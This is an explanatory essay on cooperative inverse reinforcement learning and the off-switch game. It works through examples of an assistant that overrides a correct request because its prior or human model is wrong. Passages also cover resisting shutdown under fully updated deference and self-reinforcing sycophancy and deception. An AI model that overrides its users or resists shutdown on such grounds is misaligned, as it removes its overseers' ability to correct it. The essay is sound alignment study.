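# Why a CIRL agent with an incorrect reward posterior can act suboptimally and ignore a human's correct instruction

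## How CIRL works and what its guarantee assumes

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without fully knowing what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people value and not a faulty description of it. Designers usually give an AI system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system searches for the behaviour with the highest total. A small error in the rule can ruin the result. In one of the paper's examples, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

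A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) system is designed to maximise a person's own reward function. It starts out uncertain what that function is and treats the person's actions as evidence about it. CIRL builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function by watching someone act. The older technique assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas in CIRL the person is the system's partner and may choose actions that teach it the reward function.

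A machine that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to follow instructions, since they carry information about it. It can also have a reason to disobey, because people make mistakes and a machine that has learned enough about someone can sometimes recognise one. Under certain conditions, such a machine provably does at least as well on average as one that carries out every order. But a machine with a wrong belief about the reward makes the same calculation and may override a correct order.

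### The game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, meaning any AI system. Its formal definition includes the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions. It also includes a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, a reward function R that depends on the state, both actions and θ, a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each θ specifies one version of what the human wants, so Θ is the robot's hypothesis space and contains every version it can consider.

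At the start of the game, θ is drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, which serves as the robot's prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, and receive the same reward, then see each other's action. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. Once the teaching is over and the robot acts alone, it does best by maximising reward for the average θ under that belief. In their example, a human wants office supplies, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple, and the robot's prior is uniform from 0 to 1. The human can make two items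 by hand, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each up to 2/3, and two paperclips above that. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for the even batch.

That conclusion depends on the rule the robot assumes the human follows. In the optimal equilibrium of this game, the human makes one of each only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that assumed this rule would infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, and its average estimate of θ would be about 0.22 instead of 0.17. It would still make 90 staples, so a mistake about the rule would not reduce the reward here. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent formulation, both players still know P₀, and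 the robot's change of belief still depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it saw.

Recent papers mostly use the name "assistance game". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) treats CIRL as one of the two original names for it. Hadfield-Menell described CIRL more narrowly on the podcast AXRP, as the simplest base case of a wider class.

### Instructions as evidence

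The robot turns an instruction into a belief by Bayes' theorem. For an instruction o and a parameter θ,

b(θ | o) = P(o | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. P(θ) is the prior. P(o | θ) is the human model, the robot's assumption about how likely a person who wants θ is to give this instruction. The result, b, is the posterior. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, summarise the classical argument that a decision-maker who satisfies certain axioms of consistency must update in this way and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. A CIRL robot does both. When it goes wrong, the reasoning can be flawless and the fault can lie entirely in the two inputs on the right-hand side.

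The usual human model is a noisily rational human, someone who mostly gives the best instruction and sometimes errs at random, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones. The softmax version makes the probability of an instruction proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of carrying it out and β sets the amount of noise. As β falls towards zero the human becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows the instructions become random. (Some papers put the parameter the other way up, so that a large value means a reliable human.)

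Suppose a gardening robot looks after a hedge, and each month the owner says either "cut" or "leave". Cutting is worth 1 to owners who want a trim hedge and −1 to owners who want a wild one. Leaving the hedge is worth 0 to everyone. Let β be about 0.91, which makes an owner say the wrong thing one time in four. If the robot's prior is 90% for "trim" and the owner says "leave", the two products in Bayes' theorem are 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for trim and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for wild. The posterior for trim is therefore 75%, which is also the probability the robot assigns to the owner having misspoken. The robot cuts the hedge anyway, because the expected value of cutting is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the value of leaving is 0.

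### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) introduces a simpler game for studying disobedience, called the supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a step-by-step decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden from the decision-maker. Here, θ is hidden from the robot. At each step the human orders the robot to take some action, and the robot then takes whichever action it chooses. Only the robot acts on the world. The human follows a fixed rule for giving orders and does not plan how to teach the robot, so the setting is narrower than full CIRL.

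Each action a in the current situation has a list of known features φ(a), and its reward is linear in them, given by the weighted sum θ·φ(a). For most of their results, Milli and colleagues also assume that one round has no effect on the next, so the robot never needs to give up reward in one round to learn something for a later one.

Two measures describe the robot's conduct. Its obedience in round n is the probability that it carries out the order. Its autonomy advantage is the expected reward from its own choice minus the expected reward from following the order:

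Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, robot's action) − R(sₙ, oₙ)].

Whenever the robot obeys, the two terms are equal and contribute nothing to the advantage. So a robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey, however clever it is.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the optimal robot acts on the posterior mean of θ and that its advantage is never negative. The proof is short. Let h be the history of situations and orders up to now, including the current order. The expected reward of an action a is

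E[θ·φ(a) | h] = φ(a)·E[θ | h],

because the features are known and only θ is uncertain. The action with the highest expected reward is therefore the one that would be best if θ equalled its posterior mean. Now the human's order is itself one of the actions the robot compared. The winner of the comparison has an expected reward at least as high as the order's, whatever the history was. Averaging over all histories gives Δₙ ≥ 0, with equality, ties aside, only for a robot that always obeys.

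A companion result shows that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is not, some orders will be worth overriding, and in the long run the optimal robot carries out only the orders that are optimal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traced a robot's willingness to be switched off to the same two sources: uncertainty about what the human wants and an assumption that the human chooses well.

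### Where the proof breaks

The proof of Theorem 1 represents the human only through the posterior mean E[θ | h], without specifying how people behave. The theorem assumes that the robot's posterior is correct.

Let b be the robot's posterior over what the human wants, θ. Let p be the correct posterior, which follows from how common each θ is among the people the robot serves and how those people actually give orders. Let D(θ) be the reward of the robot's chosen action minus the reward of following the instruction, if the human wants θ. The robot chooses the action that maximises expected reward under b, so E_b[D] ≥ 0. But people's average gain over having the instruction followed is E_p[D], and if b and p differ, the proof gives no lower bound on it.

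A floor does exist, and it depends on how far apart the two posteriors are. Let m be the lowest value that D can take and L the distance from m to the highest. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so subtracting the constant m from D changes nothing in the difference between the averages:

E_p[D] − E_b[D] = Σ (p(θ) − b(θ)) · (D(θ) − m).

The terms where p exceeds b are zero or positive, and dropping them can only lower the sum. In the remaining terms D(θ) − m is at most L. The sum is therefore no lower than −L times the total amount by which b exceeds p. That total is the total variation distance TV(b, p), the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Hence

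E_p[D] ≥ E_b[D] − L·TV(b, p).

An override is guaranteed to do no harm on average if the robot's expected gain is at least L·TV(b, p). The robot can compute the expected gain and the range L, but it cannot compute the distance TV(b, p) because it has no access to p.

In the hedge example, suppose the robot's prior for trim is still 90%, but only half of the owners in the district want a trim hedge. After the instruction "leave", the correct posterior for trim is 25%, but the robot's is 75%. The robot calculates that cutting gains 0.5 over obeying, when it actually loses 0.5. D runs from −1 to 1, so L is 2, the distance between the posteriors is 0.5, and the bound is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The loss is exactly as large as the bound permits, so no general bound in these terms can be tighter.

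This robot overrides an order not to cut, and an order to cut only confirms what it already expected, so it cuts the hedge either way. Over many first orders, it expects to do 0.15 better per order than a robot that simply obeys, but it does 0.25 worse. In a district where 90% of owners did want trim hedges, the same behavior would earn the 0.15 advantage. An observer who saw only the overridden order could not tell which kind of district the robot was in.

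In the example, the two priors are 0.4 apart before any order. An order to cut, which the robot expects, shrinks the gap to about 0.21, and an order to leave widens it to 0.5. Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of the order, which can magnify an error in the prior when the robot thought the order unlikely, and these are often the orders the robot is most inclined to override.

Errors can also build up over a sequence of decisions. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a related bound for Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Starting from the wrong prior changes its expected reward by at most order H²ε, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and ε is the total variation distance between the wrong and correct priors. A prior that does little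 harm over ten steps may therefore do much more over a thousand, at least in the worst case. The analysis extends to POMDPs with a prior over the unknowns, which include CIRL games.

### The conditions

For b to equal p, and for the robot then to act on it correctly, five things have to hold:

1. The reward family contains the true reward.
2. The prior gives each θ its true frequency.
3. The human model gives the true probability of each instruction under each θ.
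4. The robot correctly identifies the instruction, the alternatives the human had, and its own actions.
5. The robot's planning is exact, so that it finds the action with the highest expected reward.

Together, these assumptions guarantee a good result on average in every round, including the first. A particular person may still get a bad result, since even a correct 75% belief is wrong a quarter of the time. The robot can also do well when an assumption fails. If its beliefs are slightly off, it will often pick the same action it would have picked with correct beliefs, as with the staples. But once any assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, and the result depends on the size and direction of the error.

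When the reward family is too small, the robot cannot follow some instructions. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which acts on an estimate of θ never carries out an order unless some θ in its hypothesis space makes that order optimal. In their example, three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whenever the weights have a nonzero sum, one of the outer two actions scores higher than the middle one. The robot will therefore always override an order to take the middle action, even if the human has an excellent reason for it, such as a side effect that the features leave out. A sign error in the reward function's code can also exclude the true reward. In these cases the bound does not rule out a large loss, because p may put all its weight where b has none, which makes the distance 1 and permits a loss as large as D allows. Milli and colleagues call a negative autonomy advantage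 "rebellion regret".

Even with a correct prior, a robot can wrongly ignore an order if its model of the human is wrong. Suppose 70% of owners want trim hedges and the robot knows this. Owners misspeak 25% of the time, but the robot assumes 40%, so it discounts their orders too heavily. When told "leave", it calculates a 61% probability that the owner wants trim hedges, so it cuts and expects to gain about 0.22. The correct probability is 44%, and cutting loses 0.125 on average. Milli and colleagues show in general that the optimal robot's actions can change when it has the wrong β, because β determines whether the order outweighs the prior. Assuming too much reliability can also hurt performance. In a navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected its teacher to be and found the least regret at an intermediate level. A robot learns nothing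 from behaviour it expects to be random, but if it expects perfection, many different rewards could explain the same path.

How accurate the human model must be is disputed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in any task with continuous actions, a human policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to an inferred reward with a squared error of more than half the maximum possible. The proof uses an adversarial case in which the human deviates from the model on exactly the actions that appear in the data. If both the real and the assumed policy satisfy a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity in the reward parameters θ), the expected squared error grows at most linearly with the divergence between them. Roughly, the condition requires that an action that becomes less appealing as a reward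 parameter rises must not become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. A simple navigation problem in the paper violates this condition, but many natural biases in the experiments did not. Both results concern a single best estimate of θ rather than a full posterior, and they measure error in θ rather than lost reward, so they apply to CIRL only by analogy.

In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), however, the harm from assuming softmax noise when the human had some other bias was much larger than the differences between the biases themselves. One simulated human is short-sighted and walks to a nearby reward because the better one is too many steps away for it to plan for. A robot that assumes softmax noise infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good. Hadfield-Menell also pointed out on AXRP that when people communicate through an arbitrary code, there is no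 limit to how badly the robot can perform if it assumes a different code from the one they use.

The fourth condition matters in some ordinary situations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, fuller packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's grid-world tests, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected a route that avoided lava altogether, so it formed a badly wrong belief and acted on it. The expected loss from such an error is zero if the human would make the same choice from either set and the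 robot's and human's sets are as likely to be swapped as not. In the worst class of cases, however, the robot became confident of nearly the opposite of the truth.

Exact planning is infeasible for large problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the two-player problem to a single-agent POMDP. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers consider decisions under this kind of uncertainty computationally intractable. Their Minecraft game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so they plan approximately, using a neural network and a tree search. Approximation can eliminate the benefit entirely. The assistants they trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement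 learning algorithm, at first built almost nothing. An approximate planner may also overestimate the value of its own choice relative to the order, in which case even the first step, E_b[D] ≥ 0, fails.

Eventual learning requires less in one respect, since the prior need not be right. Milli and colleagues show that if the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its advantage converges to the maximum possible. In their setting, the posterior mean converges as long as the prior puts some weight on the true θ. In the hedge example, the owner wants a wild hedge and the robot starts at 90% for trim, or odds of nine to one in favor of trimming. With the right human model, each "leave" divides those odds by three. After one such order they are three to one and the robot still cuts; after two they are even; after three they are one to three, and it obeys. If the owner occasionally gives the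 wrong order by mistake, the robot learns more slowly but still learns. If the prior for "wild" had been zero, no number of orders would have helped. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, made a similar point to Hadfield-Menell, saying that a robot can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two but not from one that leaves out the true hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell agreed and added that in practice this means missing features.

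The human model may also be somewhat wrong, as long as its errors do not make a false θ fit the evidence better than the true one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that under certain technical conditions, when no hypothesis matches the source of the data, the posterior settles near the hypothesis that comes closest. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution predicts data from another. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. If the gardening robot expected errors 40% of the time, it would still learn what the owner wants, but more slowly, because each "leave" would divide the odds by only 1.5. If it expected errors 50% of the time,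 it would learn nothing. Above 50%, it would treat each order as evidence for the opposite wish and grow more certain of the wrong answer.

Identification errors have the same effect as errors in the human model: random ones mostly slow learning, while systematic ones can leave the robot's belief permanently wrong. Poor planning does not corrupt learning in the repeated game, because orders arrive whatever the robot does, but the robot must still plan well to use what it has learned. In a full CIRL game, a robot that plans poorly may never reach the situations it would have learned from.

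This kind of learning also assumes that θ is fixed, as CIRL's definition requires. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops that requirement. It allows the human's preference to change between rounds, even if an adversary who has seen the earlier rounds chooses the changes. It also evaluates the human and agent together by regret rather than by convergence to a single true parameter.

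## An assistant convinced of the wrong preference

In an online discussion of whether CIRL agents accept correction, one contributor gave the example of an AI assistant that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the assistant serves vanilla anyway. It reasons that it knows better, because the user may be biased against admitting to such a plain taste. An assistant less certain of the user's taste would have served chocolate.

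Suppose θ has two possible values, "loves vanilla" and "loves chocolate", and the assistant's prior is 99% for vanilla. The assistant assumes that users ask for the flavour they love 95% of the time and that their slips are independent of one another. Serving the flavour the user loves is worth 1 and serving the other is worth 0, so the assistant serves whichever flavour it considers more probable.

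A request for chocolate is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely from a chocolate lover as from a vanilla lover, so it cuts the odds on vanilla from 99 to 1 to about 5.2 to 1. The assistant still gives vanilla a probability of 84%, so it disobeys. Counting people gives the same result. Among 10,000 users of the kind the assistant expects, 9,900 love vanilla, and 495 of them ask for chocolate by mistake. The other 100 love chocolate, and 95 of them ask for it. Of the 590 requests for chocolate, 84% are mistakes.

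If both mistakes would be equally bad, a single request changes the decision only if the assistant is less sure of the preference than of the user's reliability. Here it is 99% sure that the user prefers vanilla and puts the user's reliability at 95%. It therefore expects to be right 99% of the time if it always serves vanilla and 95% of the time if it follows requests, so obeying looks worse.

Like the hedge, this calculation depends on an accurate prior. If only 60% of users loved vanilla, 93% of the assistant's overrides would be mistakes, while obeying would still please 95% of users.

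The assistant's choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If refusing a genuine request were six times as bad as granting a mistaken one, the assistant would obey the first request, because that ratio is higher than the 5.2 to 1 odds on vanilla.

### Which errors repetition corrects

The user asks for chocolate again. If the second request is independent of the first, it divides the odds in favor of vanilla by another 19, to about 0.27 to 1. The assistant's probability that the user prefers vanilla falls to 21.5%, so it brings chocolate. The table gives this probability after each request, under the original assumptions and three variations.

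| Assumptions | Before | 1 request | 2 requests | 3 requests | 4 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 99%, independent slips | 99% | 84% | 21.5% | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| Prior 99.99%, independent slips | 99.99% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 59% | 7% |
| Prior 100%, independent slips | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prior 99%, error is a lasting bias | 99% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Raising the prior from 99% to 99.99% makes the initial odds against chocolate about a hundred times longer, but overcoming them takes only four requests instead of two. Each request multiplies the odds in favor of chocolate, so fairly few requests can overcome even a very lopsided prior. An assistant that gave chocolate one chance in a billion would comply at the eighth request.

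The assistant can recover from this kind of error only if the user keeps asking. A user who accepts the vanilla after the first refusal never gives the assistant a second piece of evidence. The early mistakes must also do little harm, as with three unwanted bowls of ice cream. If the first override is irreversible, it doesn't help that the assistant would have changed its mind at the fourth request.

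If the assistant starts with a prior of zero on chocolate, no number of requests can correct it, just as with a zero prior on a wild hedge. After ten requests for chocolate, it must conclude that a vanilla lover has slipped ten times in a row, even though its own model gives this a probability of about one in ten trillion. Bayes' theorem only compares hypotheses with one another, and here there is no other hypothesis for the evidence to favour. Leaving chocolate off the list of flavours causes the same error, even if nobody explicitly sets a prior to zero.

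The fourth row comes closest to the original example. Here the assistant assumes that 5% of users have a lasting bias that makes them name the wrong flavour every time. A vanilla lover then makes *n* requests for chocolate in a row with probability 0.05 (independent slips would give 0.05ⁿ), and a chocolate lover does so with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19 for any *n*. Requests after the first add no evidence, so the probability of vanilla stays at 84% and the assistant never yields.

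A more moderate assistant might assume that most users make only ordinary slips, but that 2% of vanilla lovers have a lasting bias and ask for chocolate exactly as often as a chocolate lover would. A long run of requests for chocolate soon rules out the ordinary vanilla lovers, but it can't separate the biased ones from the chocolate lovers, because both groups make the same requests. The relative odds of these two groups therefore stay at their prior values. Biased vanilla lovers are 1.98% of all users (2% of 99%), and chocolate lovers are 1%, so the assistant ends up about 66% sure that the user prefers vanilla and keeps disobeying indefinitely. If it had assumed a biased share of 0.5%, it would have ended up about 33% sure and obeyed.

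So however many requests the user makes, the outcome depends on whether the assistant's designers guessed, before the user said anything, that secret vanilla lovers outnumber chocolate lovers. Other evidence, such as which bowl the user finishes, might settle which flavor the user prefers, but only if the assistant's model of the human links finishing a bowl to taste.

### What unlimited data does

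With a correct human model and some prior weight on the truth, unlimited requests lead the assistant to the truth, provided that different preferences lead to different behaviour. If no hypothesis describes the user correctly, the posterior settles on the closest ones by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The statistician Robert Berk published this result in 1966, and the theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart extends it to much larger families of hypotheses. If q(o) is the true frequency of instruction o, and P(o | θ) the frequency that hypothesis θ predicts, the divergence is

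D(q ‖ P_θ) = Σ q(o) · ln[q(o) / P(o | θ)].

It is zero when the prediction is exact and grows as the prediction gets worse. The prior does not affect the limit, as long as it gives the closest hypotheses nonzero probability.

The hypothesis closest to a user's behavior can still fit it poorly and be wrong about the user's preference. Suppose a user loves chocolate but, out of habit, asks for vanilla 60% of the time. The assistant has only two hypotheses, and neither describes this user. One is a vanilla lover who asks for vanilla 95% of the time, and the other is a chocolate lover who asks for it 5% of the time. The divergence is about 0.56 for the vanilla hypothesis and 1.14 for the chocolate one, so the posterior converges to the vanilla hypothesis.

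The assistant also becomes convinced quickly. If it starts at even odds and the user makes 20 requests, 12 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate, the 8 chocolate requests cancel 8 of the vanilla ones. Each of the remaining 4 multiplies the odds by 19, which makes them 130,321 to 1 in favor of vanilla. Four requests for vanilla and none for chocolate would produce the same posterior, even though the model fits those requests well and the mixed ones badly, because the posterior measures only how much more probable one hypothesis is than the other. After the 20 mixed requests, the user would have to ask for chocolate five times in a row before the assistant favored it. More requests in the same proportions would make the error worse.

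### Wrong behaviour that keeps itself going

In these examples the user's requests do not depend on what the assistant serves. Often, though, an agent's actions determine what evidence it sees, so a wrong belief can produce data that support it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study this problem using the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. An action is an equilibrium if always taking it produces data whose best-fitting hypothesis, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, makes that action look best. They use a theorem by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo about Bayesian agents whose actions become optimal given their beliefs. Under further conditions, the actions such an agent takes in the long run must belong to a set in which each action can look best given hypotheses that best fit the data produced by actions in the set.

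The main example concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The system can either agree with the user or correct them, and its objective is to gain approval. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honest correction with probability p_H. The error is in the structure of the system's model, which has a single parameter θ and assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. The model therefore cannot represent a world in which users usually approve of both.

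Let p_S be 0.6 and p_H be 0.8, so that honesty is approved more often. A system that always agrees gets approval 60% of the time, sets θ to 0.6, infers that honesty would get approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. It loses 0.2 in expected approval per answer and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. A system that always corrects gets approval 80% of the time, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting, so both habits are stable. If the system mixes the two, the best-fitting θ favours agreement whenever the system has agreed more than 75% of the time. A system that could estimate the two probabilities separately would prefer honesty whenever p_H exceeds p_S. For the misspecified system, Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5. If both are below 0.5, neither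 habit is stable, and the system can alternate between them.

A second theorem is closer to the case of the assistant that gives chocolate no probability. An agent chooses between an honest action with a fixed payoff and a deceptive one that pays well unless someone catches it. The agent can consider only a limited range of values for the probability of being caught. In the paper's experiment, the payoffs are 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for failed deception, so deception is worthwhile if that probability is below 0.45. Suppose the agent can consider nothing above 0.1, and the true probability is 0.9. However often someone catches it, its estimate settles at 0.1, the closest it can get to the truth. It calculates that deception is worth 80 on average, when the true average is −80. Deception is then the only behaviour that can persist, however high the true risk is.

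The experiments add less than the proofs. The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in repeated games of 50 steps. The prompt included the last ten outcomes as evidence. In the deception game, models set up to be overconfident deceived nearly 100% of the time even as capture became certain, and models set up to be pessimistic almost never did, even when there was no risk. But the researchers created those beliefs with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, so the models could have behaved this way just by following their prompts, without learning like a Bayesian with a restricted range of hypotheses. The sycophancy experiment is somewhat better evidence because its prompt told the models to look at what had earned a reward. The models chose honesty consistently where the theory predicted it and often switched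 back and forth where the theory predicted no stable habit.

None of this is a theorem about CIRL. Xu and colleagues' agent knows its utility function and is uncertain about what its actions will lead to, whereas a CIRL agent is uncertain about the reward itself. Their agent also has no human partner who shares its payoff and gives it instructions. Approval is the goal in the sycophancy model, but in CIRL it would only be evidence about the goal. The learning rule does carry over. A CIRL assistant makes the same single-parameter error if it serves vanilla, watches whether the user seems content, and assumes that anyone content with vanilla would dislike chocolate. It could settle on vanilla for a user who would have been happier with chocolate. An outright request for chocolate is a kind of evidence that the sycophancy model lacks, and it would break the loop unless the assistant used its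 model of the human to explain the request away too.

Xu and colleagues propose restricting the agent's range of beliefs so that it cannot represent any that would justify unsafe actions. This may be sensible for an agent that must never deceive. But when an agent has to learn what a person wants, the restriction carries the same risk as the missing flavour, because the designers may exclude the person's true preference.

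### Fully updated deference

In the cases so far, the assistant ignored requests because it became too certain too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that careful learning only postpones the problem. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia to which he was a main contributor, presents the argument in terms of shutdown.

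An AI system thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is the right one, and gives each a probability of one third. It begins to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It takes this as evidence against U₁, and is left with even odds on the other two. It could now pursue a compromise between U₂ and U₃, or it could let itself be shut down and leave matters to the humans, who tend to do fairly well by whichever function is right. Write u for the best compromise outcome, and v₂ and v₃ for what the humans would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct. Shutdown is the better of these two options when

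½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

Suppose the compromise achieves 50% of the possible value under each function and the humans would achieve 60% under the right one. The system then prefers shutdown, although it could do better than the humans if it knew the right function. With ten rival functions instead of two, an even split might achieve only 10% under each, so it would be better to defer even to quite incompetent humans. So far, uncertainty about the goal leads the system to defer, as CIRL's supporters hope.

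Arbital then adds another option, in which the system avoids shutdown, studies the humans until it knows which function is right, and pursues that function itself. If this achieves 95%, it beats the 60% from shutdown. Once the system has learned what the humans know, it has no further informational reason to defer to them. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns more.

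According to Arbital, making the system believe that it cannot learn the right function from observation would not block this option, because deference depends on the humans behaving differently according to which function is right. If they do, the system can learn the function by watching them.

A system can lose its informational reason to defer well before it is certain. A pure maximiser benefits from hearing an instruction only if some possible instruction would change what it does. The assistant that starts out 99% confident that the user prefers vanilla will serve vanilla after one request, whatever the user says, so it calculates that hearing one request has no value. Hearing two requests has some value, because two requests for chocolate would change its decision, but the expected gain is only about 0.007 of a correctly served bowl, which even a small penalty for asking would outweigh.

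One could reply that none of this does any harm if the system has learned the right values. An assistant that knows its user loves vanilla, and recognises a slip when it hears one, serves the user better by ignoring the slip. Arbital agrees that if people could write down a prior that reliably led to true human values once the system had updated on the evidence, the alignment problem would reduce to building a system with that prior. One could also argue that the fault lies in the prior rather than in updating, since more evidence tends to bring the system closer to what people want when the true reward is in the hypothesis space and the human model is correct.

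That reply assumes correct specification, which is what is in doubt. Let T be the utility function the system has after taking in all the evidence it can get, with any remaining uncertainty averaged out, and let V be what people actually value. Arbital claims that the system will then be as hard to correct as one that had T written into it from the start, and that T is likely to be far from V for every prior anyone currently knows how to write down. The claim about existing priors is an unproven judgement. But a system's posterior doesn't show whether its T is wrong. The assistant with odds of 130,321 to 1 on vanilla is equally confident whether its user really loves vanilla or loves chocolate and orders vanilla from habit, and it treats an objection as a slip in both cases. A user who loves vanilla loses little by being unable to overrule the assistant, but one who loves chocolate has no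 other remedy.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to stop it, they point out that it doesn't know the colour yet. It asks them, they tell it red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Their answer correctly resolved the system's uncertainty, but the colour was the only part of their wishes it could learn about.

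The same post records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original CIRL paper. Russell objected to the complaint that assistance games merely move the problem up a level, from specifying values to specifying how to learn them. He argued that nobody would make that complaint about a programmer who was asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number and wrote a proven square-root algorithm instead of guessing. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress towards a system that could safely act on its own, but he denied that it is progress towards a system that people can stop. He argued that nobody needs to stop the system if the rule is perfect, and that if the rule is flawed, the system pursues the wrong goal and still resists being stopped.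 Russell also maintained that the system would let itself be switched off in the end, because it starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually.

The two positions differ partly over timing. Russell's argument gives a system a reason to listen to people while it still has much to learn from them and cannot learn it as well without them. Researchers might use that period to improve their models of human behaviour. The length of the period depends on the system's own estimate of how much it has left to learn, and a misspecified model can bring that estimate close to zero while the system is still wrong. The assistant with the lasting-bias model reaches that point after a single request.

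Arbital suggests that a solution would require the system to treat the humans' attempt to stop it as evidence that its final conclusions will be wrong, even after it has taken that evidence into account. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no obvious place for such a belief, because a Bayesian agent that learns its conclusion is mistaken revises the conclusion and then trusts the new one.

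## A hotel booking in the off-switch game

The off-switch game reduces the question of whether people can stop a machine to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but does not know what it is worth to a human, who does know. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot three options. It can act at once, by disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

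Let U be the value of the action to the human. Both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not. By the robot's own estimate, acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under its belief, and switching itself off is worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, waiting is worth E[π(U)·U]. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

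Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

In the off-switch game, a positive Δ is a reason to leave the decision to the human. The autonomy advantage is also written Δ, but its sign has the opposite meaning.

### Why the robot waits for a rational human

Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Waiting then yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as the robot would get by acting at once, and at least as much as it would get by switching itself off. An inequality that holds for every value of U also holds on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns:

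E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max{E[U], 0}.

So Δ is never negative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than acting at once, which risks harm from a bad action, or switching off, which gives up the benefit of a good one.

The proof holds even if the robot's belief is wrong. A robot that is 99% sure that a terrible plan is good will still propose it and wait, and the human will stop it. The error may waste a chance to propose something useful, but it does not lead the robot to bypass the human. The robot would do that only if it also thought the human might choose wrongly.

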